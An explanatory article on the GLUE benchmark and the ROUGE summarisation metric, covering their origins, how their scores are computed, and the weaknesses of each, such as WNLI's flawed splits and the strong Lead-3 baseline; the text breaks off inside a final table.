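# GLUE and ROUGE: what their scores measured and when the scores stopped being informative

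## What benchmarks and metrics are, and how GLUE and ROUGE became standards

GLUE and ROUGE are used to score computer systems that work with language. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English sentence-understanding tasks that researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind put together in 2018. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of formulas for grading automatic summaries, which Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California published in 2004. Each became the usual way to show that a new system was better than the last one.

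### Data, metrics and benchmarks

Suppose a developer wants a program that reads a sentence from a film review and decides whether the reviewer liked the film. The developer starts with sentences that people have already labelled. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) gives the example "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one", which is labelled negative in a collection of about 11,000 such sentences.

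The developer splits the labelled sentences into a training set, a development set and a test set. During training, the program guesses a label for each sentence, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the guesses closer to the labels. The developer uses the development set to choose between versions of the program, such as four that differ only in how large those adjustments were. The version that scores best probably does so partly by luck with those particular sentences, so its score is slightly too high. To get a score without this bias, the developer tests the chosen version on the test set, which must stay unused until the end. The developer must do this only once and not go back to change the program afterwards.

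A metric is the rule that turns the program's answers into a number. If the test set has 200 sentences and the program labels 176 of them correctly, its accuracy is 88%. To interpret that figure, we need a baseline. If half the sentences are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 50%.

A benchmark fixes the tasks, the data and the scoring rule in advance so that different people's systems can be compared on the same test, and a leaderboard ranks the results in public. Conneau and Kiela reported that without a shared benchmark, each research group ran its own evaluation code with its own settings, and many datasets were so small that minor differences in set-up could change the outcome. Published results were therefore not always comparable.

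GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) requires developers to run their system on the test sentences and upload its answers to a website, which scores them. The organisers kept the test data for four of the nine datasets private, which makes it much harder to tune a system to the answers.

### A suite of tasks and a formula

GLUE includes a correct answer for every question in its nine tasks. In eight of them, including the film-review task, the answer is a label, and in the ninth it is a similarity rating. GLUE is therefore a complete test, with questions, answers and a rule for averaging the nine results into one score.

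ROUGE is a metric for text that has no single right answer, not a set of test questions. It counts the words and word sequences that a system's summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) shows how a valid summary can score zero. A news article reports that smugglers lure migrants onto overcrowded ships with discounts, and its reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is also valid, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

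A ROUGE score is always computed on a particular collection of documents and references, so it means little unless the reader knows which one. The two most important collections in ROUGE's history are the one Lin developed it for and a much larger one that researchers adopted a decade later.

### ROUGE's origin in the DUC evaluations

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation of summarising systems. *The DUC Summarization Evaluations* (Harman and Over, 2002) names a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as its sponsor. Research groups ran their systems on the same news articles, and human assessors graded the summaries. *DUC in context*, a retrospective on the first six years, reports that participation grew from 15 groups to more than three dozen.

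The grading was laborious. Assessors judged how well each summary was written and, separately, how much of the right content it covered. To judge coverage, Lin explains in *ROUGE*, an assessor went through a human-written summary in units of a sentence or less and estimated what percentage of each unit's content the system's summary also expressed. The average of these percentages was the system summary's coverage score. In 2003, on the task of writing summaries of about ten words, assessors did this for 624 summaries from each of 14 systems, or 8,736 judgments on one task out of several. Lin wrote that even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take more than 3,000 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

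A yearly evaluation is also of little use to a developer who has changed one component and wants to know the same day whether the change helped. Machine translation researchers had faced the same problem and found an inexpensive solution in BLEU, a metric that counts how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in human translations. Lin and a colleague had shown in 2003 that similar counts could work for summaries, and ROUGE packaged several such measures as software. Lin also checked the measures against the human grades that DUC had accumulated, and the results persuaded the organisers to adopt ROUGE.

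The change was immediate. In *DUC 2004*, NIST scored four of the five tasks with ROUGE alone. Assessors graded summaries by hand only for the fifth, in which systems answered a question of the form "Who is X?" from about ten articles. People still wrote the reference summaries, but only once, and NIST then gave them to the participants. From then on, anyone with the software could score new systems on the same material for free, as often as they liked, which I think helped make ROUGE a standard.

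DUC ran until 2007. According to NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences* (2002) page, it then became one track of a larger evaluation, the Text Analysis Conference. Researchers kept using ROUGE afterward, on new data.

### CNN / Daily Mail and the Lead-3 baseline

An extractive summarisation system copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive system may use words and phrases that the source doesn't contain, as people normally do. DUC's organisers had expected participants to move quickly from extraction to abstraction, but *DUC in context* reports that this mostly didn't happen. A working group that reviewed the programme in 2004 likewise credited it with progress on extractive systems for news and asked for harder tasks that would encourage abstraction (Sparck Jones, van Halteren and colleagues, 2004, *DUC Roadmap 2005*).

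Around 2015 neural networks made abstractive summarising practical, but they need a great many training examples. DUC provided only 624 pairs of document and summary from 2003 and 500 from 2004. A much larger collection came from research on question answering. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) used 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, two news sites that summarise each story in a few bullet points. Each question was a bullet point with a name blanked out, and systems learned to fill the gap from the article. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues joined each story's bullet points in their original order and used the result as the reference summary.

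The resulting dataset was hundreds of times larger than DUC's. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 pairs for training, 13,368 for development and 11,490 for testing. Articles average 781 words and punctuation marks, and summaries average 56. But each article has only one reference, whereas DUC often had several, and journalists wrote the bullet points for website readers rather than for evaluating summaries.

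An awkward fact about this dataset is how well a system can do on it without any summarising. Lead-3 is the baseline that returns an article's first three sentences. See and colleagues compared it with their own abstractive model, which beat the best earlier abstractive system by a wide margin:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' best model | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
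| Lead-3 | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

(The three columns measure overlap in single words, in word pairs and in the longest common subsequence.)

Part of the explanation is that news articles tend to put the most important facts first. DUC's organisers had run into the same problem with their own lead-sentence baselines. See and colleagues also blamed the metric. A 39-sentence article offers many equally good choices of three or four highlights, and each choice can be phrased in many ways. A system that departs from the article's opening or wording will therefore usually make different choices from the reference, so copying the opening is safer. The reference summaries reproduce a whole article sentence only 1.3% of the time, compared with 35% for See and colleagues' model. On this dataset, then, a higher ROUGE score doesn't necessarily mean that a system writes more like a person.

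### GLUE's origin and the arrival of pre-trained models

GLUE grew out of a different line of work. In the mid-2010s, many researchers wanted a general-purpose way to turn a sentence into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that captured enough of the meaning to be useful for any task. SentEval, Conneau and Kiela's toolkit, tested such vectors by leaving them unchanged and training a simple classifier on them, so that a good result had to come from the vectors.

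For tasks with two sentences, SentEval gave the classifier both sentence vectors, along with their difference and product. The system therefore had to encode each sentence without seeing the other. This is a limitation when the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. If the first describes a man on a chair rubbing his eyes and the second denies that there is such a man, it helps to line the two up word by word. By 2018 the best systems for this kind of task did so, which meant SentEval could not evaluate them.

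Wang and colleagues therefore built GLUE to accept any system that can read a sentence or a pair of sentences and return an answer, however it works internally. They also objected to SentEval's choice of tasks. Many were closely related to sentiment analysis, and systems already did so well on some that researchers learned little from the scores. The same group made the latter complaint about GLUE itself in 2019. A rival suite from 2018, decaNLP, recast ten tasks as question answering to push the field towards one unified system. Wang and colleagues considered that goal more ambitious but less practical for the moment.

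GLUE was also designed to include tasks with very different amounts of training data, from 634 examples to 393,000. A system trained from scratch can learn a lot from the largest dataset but very little from the smallest, so it needs knowledge from other tasks or data to get a good average score. Wang and colleagues expected that separate models trained only on each task's own data would eventually be uncompetitive.

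They were soon proved right. The knowledge came mostly from pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text, typically by predicting words from the words around them. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on the labelled examples of one task. In *BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's model of that name, the only part added for fine-tuning is a final layer that converts the model's output vector into a score for each possible label. If the vector has H entries and the task has K labels, the layer has K × H weights, far fewer than the rest of the model. BERT's developers made three passes over each task's training data at each of four learning rates (the size of the adjustments) and kept the version that did best on the development set, much as in the film-review example.

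GLUE's website showed the gain from these models as a single number. The strongest baseline without multi-task training, or any pre-training beyond individual words, scored 63.7, and a system that used ELMo, an earlier pre-trained model, scored 66.5. OpenAI's GPT raised the score to 72.8, and BERT's developers reported 80.5 in October 2018. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GLUE's successor, describes GLUE as a "testbed and showcase" for such models. It says GLUE suited them because it had a simple format, did not restrict model architecture, and mixed large and small tasks.

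Progress was most striking on GLUE's small tasks. In one of them, RTE, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, with about 2,500 examples for training. When GLUE appeared, systems scored about 56% on RTE, little better than chance. By July 2019, the best score had reached 86.3%.

### How ROUGE kept its place

GLUE became a standard because several influential models used it within about a year. ROUGE took longer to become dominant in summarisation, but its dominance was far more complete. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) found in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational-linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and that 69% of them reported no other metric.

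ROUGE became a standard in good part through habit. Gehrmann and colleagues trace the usual trio of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to a 2015 paper that picked them from the longer list in DUC 2004, without evidence that they were the best choice. DUC itself had switched to other variants starting in 2005. Once a few papers had reported the trio, later ones had to report it too so that their results could be compared. See and colleagues had many doubts about ROUGE, but they used it partly because it was the only way to compare their model with that of Nallapati and colleagues.

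Reviewers may also have pushed researchers to use ROUGE. In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Ehud Reiter, a researcher on text generation, reports hearing from people in the field that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever human evaluations showed. This is hearsay, though it fits the 2021 count. Reiter also describes a master's student who brought in summaries from several popular models. All of them were deeply flawed, many with invented facts, but the student had trouble accepting this because the ROUGE scores were good and every paper he had read relied on them.

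## How a GLUE score is computed

A GLUE score is the average of nine task scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues chose nine existing datasets that researchers already considered challenging, and changed the format of some so that every task became a question about a sentence or a pair of sentences.

### The nine tasks

The sizes below are those of the data files of Wang and colleagues, which contain one more WNLI training example than their paper counts.

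| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Text source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | Books and articles on linguistics |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 1,821 | Accuracy | Film reviews |
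| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do these two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 | Online news |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do these two questions mean the same? | 363,846 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 | Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How similar in meaning are these two sentences? | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | News headlines, captions, NLI data |
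| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 19,643 | Accuracy on two test sets | Ten sources, including fiction, speech and government reports |
| QNLI (Question NLI) | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | Wikipedia |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first sentence entail the second? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | News, Wikipedia |
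| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does the second sentence give the right meaning of a pronoun in the first? | 635 | 146 | Accuracy | Fiction books (test set) |

In CoLA, "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose" counts as acceptable. In STS-B, "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" have the highest possible similarity rating, 5.

The last four tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. MNLI labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one example, the premise is "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography", and the hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work". The correct label is neutral, because the premise leaves open what makes cream skimming work. MNLI's "matched" test set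 uses the same kinds of text as the training data, and its "mismatched" test set uses other kinds.

RTE has only two labels, entailment and everything else. "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" does not entail "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", although the two share nearly all their words.

Wang and colleagues made QNLI from a reading test in which people had written questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph, and a system must decide whether the sentence answers the question. For example, "When did the third Digimon series begin?" is paired with a sentence that describes the series' darker tone but gives no date, so the right answer is no. Wang and colleagues chose the questions so that the sentence most similar to the question was the wrong one about half the time, to stop systems from simply matching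 words.

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short texts in which a reader needs context or common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one, the speaker sticks a pin through a carrot, and the next sentence is "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole." The hypothesis replaces "it" with a possible referent. "The carrot had a hole" follows from the text, but "The pin had a hole" does not.

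### The metrics

Accuracy is easy to interpret when the labels are about equally common. When one label dominates, it can mislead.

Suppose 70 of 100 test sentences are acceptable English and 30 are not. System A answers "acceptable" every time, so its accuracy is 70%. System B correctly labels 60 of the acceptable sentences and 15 of the unacceptable ones, so its accuracy is 75%. The scores are close, but System A cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

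The other classification metrics start from four counts. If "acceptable" is the positive label, System B has:

- 60 true positives (TP), acceptable sentences that it calls acceptable
- 15 true negatives (TN), unacceptable sentences that it calls unacceptable
- 15 false positives (FP), unacceptable sentences that it calls acceptable
- 10 false negatives (FN), acceptable sentences that it calls unacceptable

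F1 combines precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the positive items that it finds):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

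It is 1 when every answer is right, around 0 for uninformed guessing, and negative when the answers tend to be wrong. If a system always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0. GLUE multiplies F1 and all correlations by 100:

| | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (always "acceptable") | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| System B | 75.0 | 82.8 | 37.8 |

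Only MCC clearly distinguishes a system that has learned the task from one that always gives the most common label. F1 ignores true negatives, so a system that always gives the positive label can still score high when that label is common. CoLA uses MCC, and two of the 2018 baselines scored exactly 0.0 on it.

MRPC and QQP use both accuracy and F1, with "same meaning" as the positive label. About 63% of QQP's pairs have different meanings, though the proportion in the test set differs. A system that always answers "different" would be right on most pairs but have an F1 of 0, so F1 is a useful check. F1 is a much weaker check on MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "same" gives an F1 of about 81, not far below the best 2018 baseline's 84.4.

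For STS-B, the score is the correlation between people's ratings, x, and the system's ratings, y, over all the pairs. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the ratings, so only their order matters. If people rate five pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a system rates them 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5, the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1 but the Pearson correlation is 0.75. Neither correlation would change if all the system's ratings were one point higher.

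### From predictions to a single score

Entrants upload their predictions for the unlabelled test sentences to the GLUE website, which grades them. To prevent tuning to the test set, four tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) have private test labels, and the site accepts only two submissions a day from each user. *BERT* submitted each of its two models once.

The website first averages the two results for any task that has two, including MNLI with its two test sets. It then averages the nine task scores. For the best baseline that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018, a multi-task model with ELMo, the calculation is:

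| Task | Results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0 / 84.4 | 81.2 |
| QQP | 84.3 / 63.1 | 73.7 |
| STS-B | 74.2 / 72.3 | 73.25 |
| MNLI | 74.1 / 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Sum** | | **630.25** |
| **GLUE score (sum ÷ 9)** | | **70.0** |

The 70.0 mixes accuracies with F1 scores and correlations, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. It also shouldn't be compared with zero, because a system that ignored the sentences and gave one well-chosen answer throughout each task would have a GLUE score of about 40. It would get roughly 75 on MRPC, 65 on WNLI and 50 on each of SST-2, QNLI and RTE, which would make up for getting zero on CoLA and STS-B. The weakest of the 2018 baselines, which averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence and so ignored their order, scored 58.9.

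### What equal weighting does

In their paper on SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues say they weighted tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Equal weighting makes a test item in a small task count for much more than one in a large task. WNLI has 146 test items, so one more correct answer adds 0.68 points to the WNLI score and 0.08 to the GLUE score. QQP has about 391,000 test items, and for a system at the best baseline's level, one more correct answer adds at most 0.00006 points to the GLUE score, less than a thousandth of what a WNLI answer adds.

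Equal weights also don't give the tasks equal influence on the ranking, because scores vary much more on some tasks than on others. Among the 2018 baselines, CoLA scores ranged from 0 to 35 and SST-2 scores from 80.0 to 90.4. One baseline could therefore gain up to 3.9 GLUE points over another from CoLA, but only up to 1.2 from SST-2.

Large differences between task scores can also cancel out. GenSen, a pre-trained sentence encoder, had a GLUE score of 66.2, and a single-task model with ELMo had 66.5. But GenSen was 27 points behind on CoLA and 25 points ahead on STS-B. Someone choosing between them for a particular purpose would need the task scores.

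An alternative to averaging the task scores is to rank the systems on each task and combine the rankings, as in an election. *What are the best systems?* (2022) compares the two methods on GLUE and other benchmarks. The top systems differed between the methods, and the rank-based order changed less when tasks were added or removed.

Ranking may also make a benchmark harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median was 13 under plain averaging and 22 under mean win rate, which averages the share of rival models that a model beats on each task.

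However, ranks discard the size of each lead, so a system gets the same credit for winning by 0.1 points as by 20. A system's result can also change when someone else enters a new system. A plain average avoids both problems, which I think is a reasonable case for keeping it, provided the task scores appear alongside it.

### The problem with WNLI

WNLI undermines normal development practice because the hypotheses for a single text often ended up in different parts of the data. Suppose the training set contains the carrot text with "The carrot had a hole", labelled as entailed, and the development set contains the same text with "The pin had a hole". With only 635 training examples, a system can easily memorise that the carrot text goes with "entailed". It then gives the same answer on the development set, where it is wrong.

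The simplest multi-task baseline got 7 of the 71 development items right and the best got 16, while random guessing would get about 35. A developer who uses these items to choose between versions of a system may therefore reject the version that has learned the training data best.

The WNLI test set consists of new examples from fiction, and its labels are unbalanced. The correct answer is "not entailed" for 95 of the 146 items, so always giving that answer scores 65.1%. When BERT appeared in October 2018, every trained system on the leaderboard had scored lower. BERT's developers therefore submitted "not entailed" for every item. Wang and colleagues had done the same for their baselines, which is why all 17 have a WNLI score of 65.1.

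In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) disagreed with researchers who had concluded that WNLI was broken, pointing out that people scored 95.9% on the test set. They argued that the task was hard because it had little training data and its writers had deliberately avoided simple statistical cues. I find this convincing for the test set, but it doesn't excuse the problems with the development set. Later in 2019, several groups generated extra training examples automatically, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. That improvement alone adds 2.8 points to a GLUE score.

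Published averages are also harder to compare because many papers leave out WNLI. The larger BERT model has an official GLUE score of 80.5, but the paper's results table gives an average of 82.1. The table omits WNLI and uses only one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B. Its figures also show that the average counts MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks.

*Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) notes that its average is not comparable with the leaderboard's, for similar reasons. *Mask More and Mask Later* (2022) also leaves out WNLI, citing BERT's example. Before comparing two "GLUE averages", a reader should check which tasks and metrics went into each, and whether the results come from the test or development set.

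### The diagnostic set

Entrants must also submit predictions for a tenth dataset, which doesn't count towards the GLUE score. This diagnostic set contains about 1,100 NLI examples that show which aspects of language a system can handle. Entrants use their system's MNLI classifier to make these predictions.

Wang and colleagues started with a list of linguistic phenomena, such as double negation. For each one, they looked for sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could edit into pairs illustrating it. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, to limit superficial cues. Each pair provides two examples, because either sentence can be the premise. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is not true, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight.

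The phenomena fall into four categories, and an example can belong to more than one:

- **Lexical semantics** (368 examples) concerns word meaning. "I recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not.
- **Predicate-argument structure** (424) concerns how the parts of a sentence fit together. "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke".
- **Logic** (364) covers negation, conditionals, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", numbers and time.
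- **Knowledge** (284) requires facts or common sense. A sentence about hikes around Mt. Fuji entails that there are hikes in Japan only if the reader knows where Mt. Fuji is.

The labels are unbalanced (42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction), so the metric is R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels:

R₃ = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number of correct answers. For each label k, pₖ is the number of times the system gives that label, and tₖ is the number of examples whose correct label is k. As with MCC, a perfect system gets 1, and one that always gives the same label counts as 0.

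The best baseline, a model trained separately for each task, had an R₃ of 28 (R₃ values here are multiplied by 100). The multi-task version of the same model got only 22, even though it had the best GLUE score. Six language-processing researchers who labelled a sample of 100 examples averaged 80.

The best baseline's scores also varied greatly between phenomena. It scored 85 on universal quantifiers, where words like "all" often indicate the answer, but −26 on restrictivity, which is whether a modifier narrows what a noun refers to. For instance, finishing "all of my homework due today" doesn't mean finishing all of my homework.

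Models with attention, a mechanism for directly comparing the words of the two sentences, had particular trouble when a word such as "no" reversed the usual direction of entailment. "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet", but "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets". The models tended to treat a deleted word as a sign of entailment in both cases.

Wang and colleagues recommended using the diagnostic set to compare different models on the same category, rather than one model across categories, because the choice of examples is somewhat arbitrary. By July 2019, the best GLUE score had passed the human baseline of 87.1, but performance on the diagnostic set had reached only 42.

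### What GLUE was meant to measure, and what it leaves out

Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage systems that understand language beyond a single task, type of text or dataset. They designed GLUE to reward knowledge shared across tasks, but the rules don't require a single system to perform all nine. BERT's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of their model for each task. Their GLUE score shows that the pre-trained model adapts well when it has labelled examples of each task, which is a narrower ability than general language understanding.

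The tasks also cover only part of what people do with language. All nine are in English, so a GLUE score isn't evidence of ability in other languages. The inputs are single sentences or pairs of short texts, so the tasks don't test whether a system can follow an argument through a long document or keep track of a conversation.

GLUE also leaves out text generation. When the same group selected tasks for SuperGLUE, they required each task to have an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgments of quality. Some text-generation tasks did not meet this requirement because of problems with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE.

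## How a ROUGE score is computed

A ROUGE score measures how much wording a system's summary (the candidate) shares with the reference. It ranges from 0 to 1, and most papers multiply it by 100. Capital letters and punctuation normally don't affect the score.

### ROUGE-N

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Police killed the gunman" contains four 1-grams and three 2-grams ("police killed", "killed the" and "the gunman"). For each n-gram, the program takes the smaller of its counts in the two texts and adds these up:

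matches = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference)

Taking the smaller count, or "clipping", prevents a candidate from earning credit by repetition. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidate "the the the the" has one match rather than four, because the reference contains "the" only once. Recall and precision follow from the matches:

recall = matches / number of n-grams in the reference

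precision = matches / number of n-grams in the candidate

F1 combines the two with the same formula as in GLUE.

Lin compared versions of ROUGE using the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of the reference's four words, so ROUGE-1 is 3/4 for both. Each also shares one of the reference's three pairs of adjacent words, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 is 1/3 for both, even though the second candidate reverses who killed whom. Recall, precision and F1 are equal here because all the sentences have four words.

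### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L takes word order into account without requiring the words to be adjacent. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

recall = LCS / m

precision = LCS / n

F1 combines the two as before. To find the LCS, a program fills in a table with a row for each reference word and a column for each candidate word. If the two words match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it is the larger of the values above and to the left. Anything outside the table counts as 0. For "police kill the gunman", the result is:

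| | police | kill | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom-right cell gives an LCS length of 3 ("police the gunman"), so ROUGE-L is 3/4. For "the gunman kill police", the LCS is only "the gunman", because "police" comes first in the reference and last in the candidate. Its ROUGE-L is 2/4, so the more accurate candidate now scores higher.

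### Sentence-level and summary-level ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L has two versions for summaries of several sentences. The sentence-level version treats each summary as one long string. The summary-level version compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately, and a reference word counts as matched if it belongs to the LCS in any of these comparisons. The program then divides the number of matched words by the length of the whole reference to get recall, and by the length of the whole candidate to get precision.

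For example, take the reference "The storm closed the airport and blocked two roads" and the candidate "Floods blocked two roads. The storm closed the airport." Both have nine words. When each is treated as a single string, their LCS is "the storm closed the airport", so sentence-level ROUGE-L is 5/9, or 55.6. At summary level, each candidate sentence is compared with the reference separately. The first matches "blocked two roads" and the second matches "the storm closed the airport". Together they cover eight of the nine reference words, for a score of 88.9. The summary-level score depends on word order within sentences but mostly not on the order of the sentences.

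Papers often use "ROUGE-L" for both the sentence-level and the summary-level version of the score. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a widely used Python package, calls the first `rougeL` and the second `rougeLsum`. See and colleagues reported the summary-level version, so a developer comparing a new system with theirs needs `rougeLsum`.

### ROUGE-W, ROUGE-S and ROUGE-SU

ROUGE-L gives the same credit for scattered matches as for an unbroken phrase. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is A B C D E F G, with each letter standing for a word. The candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D each share a longest common subsequence of four words with the reference, so both score 4/7.

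ROUGE-W, the weighted version, favours the unbroken match. It divides the LCS into runs of consecutive words and raises the length L of each run to a power w, typically 1.2:

recall = (Σ Lʷ)^(1/w) / m

The first candidate has one run of four words and still scores 4/7, or 57.1. The second has four runs of one word each, and its score falls to 45.4.

ROUGE-S counts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words in sentence order with any number of words between them. A four-word sentence has six skip-bigrams. "Police kill the gunman" shares three of these with the reference: "police the", "police gunman" and "the gunman". Without a limit on the gap, ROUGE-S also counts pairs of words that have little to do with each other, so users can set a maximum. ROUGE-S4 allows at most four words between the pair.

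A candidate with the reference's words in reverse order would share no skip-bigrams and score zero. ROUGE-SU avoids this by also counting single words, so a four-word sentence has ten units instead of six. This is equivalent to adding a start marker to each sentence and pairing it with every word.

Lin's third candidate, "the gunman police killed", shows how much the choice of version matters:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S | ROUGE-SU |
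|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 6/10 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 4/10 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/6 | 6/10 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rank the scrambled third sentence highest. ROUGE-L gives it the same score as the sentence that reverses the meaning, because ROUGE-L can count either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both.

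### Several references and many documents

When a document has several references, the program can average the scores against them or keep only the best one. Suppose two references have ten words each, and a candidate shares six words with the first and two with the second. Averaging gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 40%, while keeping the best score gives 60%.

With several references, *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) recommends using the average score for summaries, because a document can have many equally good ones. It recommends the best match for translation and for questions that ask for a definition, where matching one correct answer is enough. Lin's program, ROUGE-1.5.5, uses the average by default, while *ROUGE Score* in TorchMetrics, a Python library of metrics, uses the best match. The two methods give the same result on CNN / Daily Mail because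 each article has only one reference.

To score a system on a whole test set, ROUGE-1.5.5 by default scores each summary and averages the results, so every document counts equally. It can also pool the words of all documents first, which gives long summaries more weight. If a system matches 5 of 10 reference words on one document and 9 of 90 on another, averaging gives a recall of 30% (the mean of 50% and 10%), while pooling gives 14%.

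### Why F1 replaced recall

The "recall-oriented" in ROUGE's name reflects DUC's tasks, which set a summary length. That length ranged from 10 to 400 words over the years and was about 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words, for several tasks in 2004. With the length limited, a system couldn't raise its recall just by writing more, so Lin's program at first reported only recall. He added precision and F1 in version 1.5 for summaries without an enforced length.

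Such summaries became common with neural systems, which, as Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) note in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, did away with length requirements. An example from Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, shows why recall alone then becomes a problem. The reference is a 13-word summary of reviews of a phone: "The phone is very lightweight. The display is also very bright and clear." One candidate is "Lightweight phone. Bright screen. Screen is very clear." The other rambles for 46 words and mentions that the phone was a gift to a girlfriend. Their ROUGE-1 scores are:

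| Candidate | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (8 words) | 6 | 46.2 | 75.0 | 57.1 |
| Rambling (46 words) | 9 | 69.2 | 19.6 | 30.5 |

The rambling summary wins on recall, partly because it picks up extra matches on "the", "is" and "and". F1 reverses the order.

Cutting every summary to a fixed length would also have solved this problem. Nallapati and colleagues objected that researchers chose different limits for different datasets, which made results hard to compare. They used F1 on full-length summaries instead, because it penalises excess length without requiring a limit. F1, which See and colleagues also reported, is now the standard choice.

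F1 still depends on summary length. When Sun and colleagues had the same system produce summaries of different lengths, its ROUGE F1 changed with length in a clearly non-linear way. Part of the difference between two systems' scores may therefore come from the length of their summaries.

### What the formula cannot see

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Tuesday", which has eight words and seven word pairs. The recall of three candidates is:

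| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
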